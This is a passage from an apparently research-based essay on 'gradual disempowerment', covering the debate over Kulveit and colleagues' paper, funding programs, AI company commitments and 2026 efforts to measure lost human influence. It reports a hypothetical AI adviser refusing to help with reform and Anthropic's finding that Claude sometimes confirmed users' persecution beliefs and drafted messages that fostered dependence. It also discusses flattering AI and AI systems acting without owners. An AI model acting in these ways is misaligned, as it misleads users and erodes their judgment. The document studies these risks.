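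Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues were also able to publish the argument academically. *Position* (2025) appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

A lack of expertise explains the quality of the result better than it explains the delay. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the problem needed economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, among others, but nobody in the group listed a department in those fields. If the research could not have started without such experts, they would probably have joined the field first. Instead, AI researchers read the relevant social science and wrote the paper themselves, much as Garfinkel had done in 2021.

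"Gradual Disempowerment" does not cite Garfinkel's essay, although its section on the state makes a similar argument. It does cite work by Bostrom, Alexander, Christiano, Critch, and Korinek and Stiglitz. Garfinkel's essay was one of the field's clearest statements of the political argument, but four years after its publication, researchers in the field were apparently not drawing on it.

A social scientist might have written a better paper than *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences criticized accounts of gradual disempowerment for using sociology, economics and political science only superficially. He objected especially to the passive role they give the public.

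### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Greenblatt's main objection was that people with trustworthy AI could ask it whether they were about to lose power. Shareholders would vote against any arrangement that would take away their control of a company, and officials would do the same in government. Looking after their own interests would be enough, so they would not have to cooperate. Davidson added, as Shulman had in 2021, that few people would need to reach an agreement.

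Kulveit replied that the critics were overlooking whom the AI would serve. He thought a ministry's AI would probably be aligned with the ministry, and that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Another reply described a hypothetical AI adviser that correctly tells its user that only a massive reform of government will help. The adviser then refuses to assist with the reform because the government's own systems oversee it, and offers mental health advice instead.

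People also ignore good advice. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences cannot give them wisdom they do not want. Political leaders already appoint advisers who tell them what they want to hear. And in a competitive industry, a company that waits hours for its directors to consider a warning may lose to one whose AI can simulate a directors' meeting in seconds.

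Greenblatt had a good answer to the point about speed, which was that owners can let AI make every decision and still collect the profits. The remaining disagreement was about whether keeping AI loyal to people uses up resources once or slows growth permanently. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one gives up a fifth of its own to ensure its AI stays loyal. If both then grow at the same rate, that group keeps about 44 percent of the total forever. If keeping its AI loyal instead makes it grow more slowly than the other group every year, its share shrinks toward zero, as with Bostrom's hobbyists.

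Davidson also tried to make the best case that gradual disempowerment could happen even with alignment fully solved. In it, companies could make truthful AI but choose not to, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. Governments want AI that justifies their own policies, so nobody is warned about the disempowerment. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected but still did not consider it a major threat, since employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

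These arguments make it hard to see how everyone could lose power if every AI were honest and loyal to a particular person. Like Shulman's argument, they give much less reason to think that people who have only their labor to bargain with would keep their power.

### Whether people would still own the economy

Davidson accepted that people would stop earning wages, but not that they would lose their economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, leaving the AI systems little to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and give people the money.

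Supporting everyone would not be expensive either. Greenblatt estimated that feeding all of humanity costs about 1 percent of world output. Another participant objected that maintaining today's standard of living would take about 100 percent of today's output, but even that would be only 1 percent of the output of an economy a hundred times larger. The difficulty is whether those who control the income would have a reason to share it.

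Davidson suggested giving everyone a one-time payment from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. This would improve on annual payments because people wouldn't depend on the government for new money each year, though it would still have to protect their property. A participant answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that losing property is also worse for people without wages, since a worker who loses their savings can keep working, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

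Mowshowitz goes further than the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He divides the challenge into two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they must keep control of a world in which AI obeys its users but outcompetes people at nearly everything. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome of Phase 2 and says he had been trying to explain this for some time, with little success.

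Mowshowitz wrote much of his defense in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was far from convinced. Cowen doubted that AI systems in China and the United States would collude against people, and expected checks and balances to continue. Mowshowitz answered that the argument requires no collusion. Cowen had looked for an adversary that the scenario did not need. According to the framing explanation, alignment researchers do the same because of their field's founding texts. But Cowen is an economist, so the habit may have other sources too.

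The paper caused some of the confusion. Mowshowitz thought it relied on an unstated seventh assumption, that people will increasingly set AI systems free to pursue goals on their own because anyone who keeps control will lose to those who do not. He considered it obvious that many AI systems would soon have no human owner in any meaningful sense.

Competition explains why people would hand over decisions to AI, but it does not obviously explain why they would give up the proceeds. As Davidson argued, an owner can compete by letting AI earn as much as possible without supervision, and still own what it earns. The argument that owners would lose the proceeds too depends on a further condition, such as legal rights for AI, a culture that approves of machines replacing people, or owners who have legal control but no actual control.

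Kulveit's example of nominal control was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in how to spend the money. It still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A reader objected that this history looks more like a series of sudden defeats than a quiet process, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully.

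### Whether a sudden break would come first

If an AI takeover happens first, the gradual process won't have time to finish. Kulveit agreed that the risk of a sudden loss of control was unacceptably high, and that his own scenario mattered most if no such loss came first. But he thought gradual disempowerment made coups more likely. Laine had given one reason for this, that fewer people would have to go along with an order. A co-author of the paper said that this kind of effect on takeover risk was a large part of the reason for studying gradual disempowerment. People who worry mainly about takeover therefore have a reason to study it too.

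The pace of disempowerment also affects when to start work on it. Davidson and Karnofsky both saw the slowness of the harm as a reason to wait, but "gradual" may not mean slow. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's summary of the paper, which gives a timescale of five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. One LessWrong reader worried that the name would make people imagine many decades.

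Mowshowitz liked the idea of asking aligned AI for a solution, but only as a fallback, because some decisions, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone, may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone asks the AI.

Jedlička expects a different kind of break, caused by people, not machines. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes the danger worse, but Jedlička thinks both leave out feedback that would slow or stop it. When people believe a technology threatens them, they organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI.

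Such resistance might begin well before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how societies develop or govern it. A movement that believed superintelligence was near could halt the technology even if the belief was wrong. Outcomes might also differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over AI companies, so a single global slide into disempowerment is less likely.

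This is a good criticism of how smoothly the paper expects disempowerment to proceed. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but mainly to explain how AI surveillance and weapons could prevent it, which assumes that people wait until those tools exist. But resistance may fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. The gradual scenario might also unfold for a long time before any revolt began.

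The timing matters because most of these forms of resistance relied on the other side needing people's labor. Screenwriters could strike in 2023 because studios still needed their scripts, and the British government that sent soldiers against the machine-breakers still needed people to be soldiers. People have often resisted new machines, but never against an opponent that could do without people altogether.

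## Careers, grants and research programs since 2024

By 4 April 2025, within about three months of the publication of *Gradual Disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours had a profile of the danger the paper describes, written by Cody Fenwick. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people choose careers addressing the world's biggest problems. Funding came later, and much of it was for work on a related danger, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

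### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, Fenwick calls the problem potentially very important but is "very uncertain" how likely it is. The profile recommends more research to find out whether the danger is real and to look for remedies. It suggests that people with backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science could be especially useful, along with machine learning researchers.

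Fenwick also gives four reasons not to prioritize the problem, most of them similar to the ones readers of Kulveit's essay gave. One is that a future in which people had lost control might not be so bad.

The profile doesn't estimate how many people work on gradual disempowerment. It lists four organizations where someone might do relevant research, including Kulveit's group ACS and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

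80,000 Hours changed its ranking of world problems soon afterward. That June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explained that AI had been at the top since 2016, but that the main profile had mostly concerned AI with goals at odds with human interests. This is direct evidence for the takeover-framing explanation, because it shows what an influential adviser had been telling newcomers for nine years. The new ranking put AI-enabled power grabs near the top and gradual disempowerment among the "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours considered more speculative.

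In January, Small Wars Journal (2026) printed a copy of the list, which ranked power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second, engineered pandemics third and "emerging challenges" fourth. Gradual disempowerment was in the fourth group, which ranked above war between great powers and climate change. But it had no rank of its own, because the group also included very different subjects, such as the moral status of digital minds and the governance of outer space.

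### Where the labor-leverage argument went

*Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours' piece on the problem it ranks second, makes the labor-leverage argument much as Garfinkel did in 2021, including the warning that "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite".

The argument is only one part of that profile, which also covers military coups by people who control AI weapons, companies that outgrow the rest of the world economy, and manipulation of what people believe. The profile's main example is a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems secretly favor its executives while advising the government. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is rising, but the story focuses on the executives' hidden influence. A version in which officials lose interest in people they no longer need would be closer to the labor-leverage model.

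Announcing the profile in *New 80k problem profile*, its author listed the three best pieces of work on power concentration so far: *Gradual Disempowerment*, the intelligence curse, and a piece on AI-enabled coups. The author wished people better understood which of these three dangers mattered most, because many remedies helped with only one. For example, checking AI models for secret loyalties could prevent a coup but would not give a government any new reason to fund schools.

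80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people" trying to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who did so full time. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. If "a few dozen" means about 40, there were about 25 people on alignment and control for each person on power concentration, and only some of those 40 would have studied lost leverage.

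Even so, 80,000 Hours advised most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and tighter government control of AI companies might make it easier for officials to seize power. In 2020, Muehlhauser had called this kind of doubt about whether an action helps or harms "sign uncertainty". Even a problem ranked second in the world can therefore attract few workers when the adviser isn't sure what they should do.

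In response to the announcement, a Coefficient Giving employee said they thought the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover. They wrote that the field had historically focused more on misalignment, "but I'm not sure if that choice has held up". They hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the risk by 2027, warned that the first 50 would find it difficult, and invited applications for career-change funding from people with plans. This was one employee's opinion, but it is striking because the organization had ranked automation third in 2016.

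### Grants for work on concentrated power

The first public grant program on the subject began in 2024, before the 2025 paper, when the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven power concentration. The institute warned in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* that AI could leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent". One of its 13 suggested topics was how people could keep their agency "in a world of unvalued labour", including forms of redistribution other than taxes.

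The institute funded 13 projects, and at least nine were mainly about something other than people losing economic and political leverage. Journalists at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and CalMatters received money to investigate AI companies' influence, and OpenMined received money to build a system that pays the owners of data. Other projects studied antitrust law, surveillance and online manipulation. Of the nine, the closest to the loss of leverage was a Formation Research project to forecast how power structures might become permanent.

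This partly tests the funder explanation. The institute asked for work on lost leverage, but only as one topic among many. Judging by the list of winners, few strong proposals on it seem to have arrived, though the reviewers may also have turned some down. The institute also ruled out proposals that only strengthened existing ways of limiting power, which might have discouraged people who wanted to study unions or welfare states.

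As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of no other public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, although more money was available privately. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, addressed leverage much more specifically. Longview observed that people seeking power have historically needed the cooperation of employees, soldiers, officials and judges, any of whom could object. One of its 12 priority areas, "political economy for a changed world", covered falling wages, mass unemployment and governments whose revenue no longer depends on their citizens. Longview called the last of these an "intelligence resource curse", a term very similar to the one Drago had introduced 18 months earlier.

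Longview offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. It also offered to pay for postdoctoral positions and to buy professors out of their teaching. This money could bring in the political scientists and economists the field had lacked. But Longview wanted quick results and tightly focused proposals on how a small group might gain extreme control, so a five-year historical study of how states treat people they do not need would have been a poor fit.

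Smaller amounts came from other sources. In 2026 EA Funds, which distributes donations from people in the effective altruism movement, announced a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start. It replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, and its main subjects include "post-AGI governance", meaning how societies might govern themselves once AI can do most work. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, enough for a pilot project but not a research institute. In *Coordination and accountability*, Foresight Institute invites work on how people can stay empowered as they delegate more to AI.

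Foundations outside the AI risk field also funded related work. Humanity AI, a joint philanthropic initiative, announced more than $18 million in grants, including money for 12 organizations working on subjects such as workers' rights and democratic institutions. The labor-leverage argument connects these two subjects, but an organization can work on either one without studying what happens to democracy when employers stop needing workers.

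| Funder | Amount | Closest subject to lost leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Up to $4 million | Human agency when labor has no value |
| Longview Philanthropy, 2026 | Typically $100,000 to $2 million a year per grant | Governments that do not depend on their citizens for revenue |
| EA Funds, 2026 | About $1 million to start | Governance after AGI |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing call, 2026 | $10–30 million | Shrinking tax revenue from labor in poorer countries |
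| Humanity AI | More than $18 million | Workers' rights and democratic institutions |

Most of the money in the table will pay for other things, so the total would greatly overstate what funders spend on work on the loss of human leverage.

### Coefficient Giving's much larger budget

Spending on the rest of AI safety grew at the same time. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

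The institute's entire $4 million program equaled about 2.4 percent of Coefficient's commitments in 2024. To keep up with Coefficient's growth, funders would have to put about $24 million into power concentration in 2026. If they divided it equally among Longview's 12 areas, political economy would receive $2 million, or 0.2 percent of what Coefficient expected to commit. The even split is only an illustration, and Coefficient is not the whole field. Even so, funding for research on leverage could grow several times over while its share of AI safety money fell.

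Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, was due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Of the large grants Coefficient singled out, the most relevant to the loss of leverage was $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which was adding programs on the economics of AI. Better data on automation would help anyone studying leverage, but Epoch mainly tracks where AI is heading.

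Coefficient Giving's two calls for proposals divided the problem much as Karnofsky had in 2016. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, gave deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control over it as two examples of catastrophe. None of its six subject areas mentioned lost leverage, though an applicant could have proposed research on it under "strategic analysis and threat modeling". Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its grants would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

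The other call came from Coefficient's global health and wellbeing program and offered $10–30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). In *RFP*, Mousa (2026) warned that labor tax revenue in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa could shrink, weakening the financial basis of health and welfare systems. The labor-leverage argument starts from the same loss of revenue, but it is about whether a government would still want to pay for clinics, whereas Mousa was asking how it could still afford them. Coefficient's separate AI fund covered work focused mainly on catastrophic risk.

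So a proposal to study whether states would neglect their citizens after automation did not clearly fit either call. It was too political for the health program's questions about cost-effectiveness, and it was not an example of misuse or loss of control. A determined applicant could have made it fit either one, but people deciding what to study may look first at what funders ask for.

Coefficient supported relevant work indirectly. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that several of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy, including Carlsmith and Davidson, had left during 2025. He was glad that organizations such as the research group Forethought could now host such work. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported that both Coefficient and Longview were recommending Forethought to donors.

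Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The article points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value. The arrangement would be even odder for research on leverage, whose donors would owe their fortunes partly to the automation its researchers warn about. These donors may still fund the research, but people without leverage would again be relying on the goodwill of owners.

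### Research groups and official reports

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper by Kulveit and colleagues as a position paper, a category for arguments about what the field should think or do. The reviewers found the argument worth debating at one of the main AI conferences, but did not necessarily agree with it. The conference version had a blunter title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. At about the same time, in July 2025, some of its authors helped organize a workshop in Vancouver on whether any good and stable society could exist after AGI.

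Forethought has had more visible influence on what people work on. 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on the new ranking, and many of the "emerging challenges" on the list came from a Forethought paper. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, open until February 2026, offered newcomers seed funding, expert advice and introductions to funders, without requiring the right expertise or even a concrete idea. The offer was for work on extreme power concentration and AI-enabled coups but did not mention gradual disempowerment.

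The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most prominent official report, gives the problem less room. Neither its section on loss of control nor its section on jobs fully covers lost leverage. Forethought's researchers have contributed to the report, so unfamiliarity with the argument is unlikely to be the reason. A report that has to summarize scientific evidence for governments will naturally say more about dangers researchers have tested in a laboratory. The Singapore Consensus could include gradual disempowerment more easily because it sets priorities for future research.

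By 2021, people in the field had stated and discussed the labor-leverage argument (the first two of the four levels), and by 2025 a few of them were doing sustained research on it (the third). In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and RAND published attempts to measure lost human influence. The argument reached the fourth level when Longview asked for work on governments that no longer depend on their citizens. Gradual disempowerment in the wider sense, where even owners and officials lose control, has reached the third level but has much less money earmarked for it.

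### What AI companies have promised

The leading AI companies have published rules against helping people seize power, but these do not cover a state that merely neglects its citizens. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to refuse to help, as those people might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

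This rule is meant to restore one kind of leverage through the AI systems themselves. If an army of AI systems would refuse to fire on protesters, a ruler would still have reason to fear a protest. But the rule depends on the company that trains the model, and protesters cannot enforce it. It also applies only to illegitimate uses of power. If a government stopped funding universities because it no longer needed graduates, and parliament approved the cut by an ordinary vote, an AI that followed the constitution perfectly would have no reason to refuse to draft the budget.

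Much of the policy appears to be unwritten, judging by Longview's call for proposals. Longview asks applicants to work out which systems companies should refuse to supply to governments, and to develop published rules for models that governments, armies or the companies themselves use. Forethought says it is advising staff at leading companies on some of these risks, but the companies don't have to follow its advice.

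The programs that companies fund deal mainly with the economic side. In June 2025 Anthropic started an Economic Futures Program, which collects policy proposals and gives grants for research on how AI affects work and the economy. It has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits and $200 million to a partnership with the Gates Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 and has hired a Coefficient staff member to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease. These programs may do a great deal of good without giving anyone more power over a company or a state.

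Leaders of AI companies have gone further in their statements. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract might fail if people lost that economic leverage. This is the labor-leverage argument, and it is more specific than *Machines of Loving Grace*, the earlier essay that Kulveit had criticized as vague on this point. Amodei expressed concern but did not promise to slow automation to preserve anyone's bargaining power.

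### An idea that news readers had not heard of

In October 2026, 21 months after the paper appeared, CBS News still introduced gradual disempowerment as something new, in a story titled *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The headline added that it might be the hardest to stop. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, told CBS that many people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centers, but that the idea of AI taking over just by doing its job "is not in the mainstream consciousness".

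CBS explains the mechanism with an invented firm, Hammer Co., whose owner has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire them. Then a competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, and the owner must buy them too or go out of business. Kulveit explains the political step with the paper's comparison to oil states.

Much of the article is about a different worry, that people will forget how to do things. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction", deliberately keeping people involved at certain steps. This could preserve skills and catch mistakes, but it would do less to preserve leverage, since a company that adds a human checkpoint voluntarily can remove it when it becomes expensive. For example, a surgeon who approves a robot's decisions only because hospital policy requires it would gain little by striking.

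The headline is weak evidence of how well AI researchers know the idea. Editors like to promise readers something new, and researchers can know about a subject for years before a television network covers it. But the headline does count against the claim that the idea is common knowledge. Public awareness matters more for this danger than for many technical ones, because people would have to use their leverage while they still have it, and most do not know that anyone thinks they might lose it.

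### Whether money led or followed

Funding mostly followed the research. The Future of Life Institute's call came out before Laine's essay and the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, but Kulveit had been discussing his idea with other researchers since about mid-2023. The career profile came out after the paper, followed by the new ranking. Longview's call for work on an "intelligence resource curse" came only in 2026, when there was already a literature using the phrase.

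This order counts against the strong version of the funder explanation. So does 80,000 Hours' decision to put power concentration second on its list while Coefficient, its largest funder, was still describing catastrophe mainly as misuse and loss of control. An organization that simply repeated its funder's assumptions would not have done that, although some of Coefficient's staff evidently agreed with the change.

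Scarce money may still have limited research on the subject without preventing publication. A few people can write an essay or a position paper without a dedicated grant, but they can't easily run surveys in 30 countries or hire a team of political scientists. Grantmakers also favored scenarios with a culprit, such as a company executive or a head of state. The framing explanation predicts this, since it is easy to imagine a person seizing power in place of a misaligned AI. But the lower-probability explanation predicts it too, because critics such as Davidson had argued that rule by a few was much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

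Longview's grants should make it easier to tell how much a lack of funding delayed this research. Most will last between 6 and 18 months, so results should begin to appear in 2027. If research on how states treat citizens they no longer need then expands quickly, a lack of money was probably holding it back, but if most applicants chose to study secret loyalties and autonomous weapons instead, too few researchers wanted to work on the question.

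## Attempts to measure lost human influence, 2026

One possible reason researchers neglected the gradual loss of human influence is that nobody could see how to study it. In 2026 economists, an AI company and a policy institute each tried to measure part of it. They made progress on measuring how much AI the economy produces and how far individuals defer to AI advice, but did not measure people's bargaining power over states and firms.

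### The indicators proposed in 2025

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggested indicators for researchers to track. The economic ones were the labor share (the fraction of national income paid to workers), AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggested tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

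Only the labor share has a long official record, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates every quarter. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 53.0 percent for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure is preliminary and due for revision on 8 December. In March BLS had reported 53.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, also a record low at the time. It has since revised its data, so the drop of 0.8 points is approximate. These figures are not directly comparable with the share of around 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues gave, because theirs covers the whole American economy and nonfarm businesses produce only about 76 percent of GDP.

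The labor share's record low fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the share began drifting down around 2000, long before AI could do office work. Employers also needed as much labor as before. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation and hours worked rose 0.2 percent, so a general strike would have stopped about as many hours of work as a year earlier.

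Even if the whole 0.8-point drop was real and continued at the same rate, the share would take about 45 years to fall to 5 percent. In the milder economic outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the share gradually tends toward zero, but nine months of data cannot show whether this decline has begun.

AI's share of GDP is harder to find because the American national accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), have no line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, explains that the bureau's product tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade but have no category solely for AI. Economists have to infer AI's contribution from other categories. Axios reported an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points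 to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent. In June, BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated American spending on AI computing from the electricity that data centers use. They converted the electricity into hours of work by each type of chip and multiplied those hours by rental prices. By this method, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

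They also proposed treating AI as if it were a foreign country that trades with the human economy. In this accounting, AI imports electricity and computing equipment, sells its answers to people, and invests by training new models. This comes close to the measure Kulveit and colleagues had asked for, which would separate AI from both labor and capital. In a companion brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey put this "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion.

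The share is small, but AI output is growing fast. Each year, spending on running trained models grew about 2.4-fold and the price of output of a given quality fell by about 94 percent, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Together, these changes increased output about 39-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey caution that higher benchmark scores may not mean more economic value. They also had to assume that companies split their computing equally between training models and running them.

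These figures show how much AI there is, but not who makes the decisions. The same growth in output could come from people asking for more recipes or from AI systems negotiating contracts without supervision.

The baseline model in BEA's early estimates also links AI to a shift toward younger and less educated workers, the opposite of Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will stop hiring junior staff first. This result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

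Nobody appears to publish the fraction of major decisions made by AI, or an index of whether people can understand the law. Measuring the fraction requires a definition of who has made a decision. For example, a manager who approves 400 AI recommendations in a day without reading them is still formally in charge of each decision. An index of whether people can understand the law would be hard to interpret, because people struggled to understand tax codes long before AI.

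### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to measure how often people give up their own judgment to an AI assistant. They analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

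Under one definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In the accompanying example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about nature than they really do, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

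A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They classified conversations in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
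2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.
3. Opus summarized what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

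For actions, occasionally asking a question such as "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life as severe.

For conversations that people had also rated, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation that people had not rated severe. The screening model also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The rates are therefore rough, especially for severe cases.

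Anthropic gave these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In severe cases involving actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, and users came back to ask what to say next.

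About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5 percent each for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of all conversations.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

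Anthropic keeps most conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. From late 2024 to late 2025, the proportion with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The proportion also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase.

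The increase still may not mean that people were becoming more dependent. Anthropic released new models around the same time, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people submit ratings to complain about mistakes, and personal conversations make up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

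Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. These ratings support one step in the best case Davidson could make for gradual disempowerment, which is that companies supply flattering AI because customers prefer it.

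Training on such preferences could make the problem worse, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. On these artificial prompts at least, standard training neither strongly encouraged nor corrected the behavior.

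The study covers only one assistant, made by the company that ran the study. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, which lets other researchers repeat the analysis on rival assistants. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone became more dependent over months.

*Who's in Charge?* later appeared as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the conference's page for the paper. Unlike the position paper the conference had accepted a year earlier, it reported data. Researchers could not have done this work in 2014 or 2021, because it required an assistant that millions of people used and a model able to rate their conversations. Low tractability is therefore a fair explanation for the delay in this part of the subject.

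### RAND's model of group decisions

RAND, an American policy research institute, studied groups instead of individuals. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a choice by agreeing with one another. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

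One classification lists three ways people can lose control of a group's decisions. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. Under agenda control, people still make the final choice, but AI determines which options they see.

As an example of how the counting works, five people on a hypothetical city council vote on the school budget by simple majority, so any three of them can decide it.

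| Council | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people and two AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people and six AI systems | 6 | 462 | 0 |

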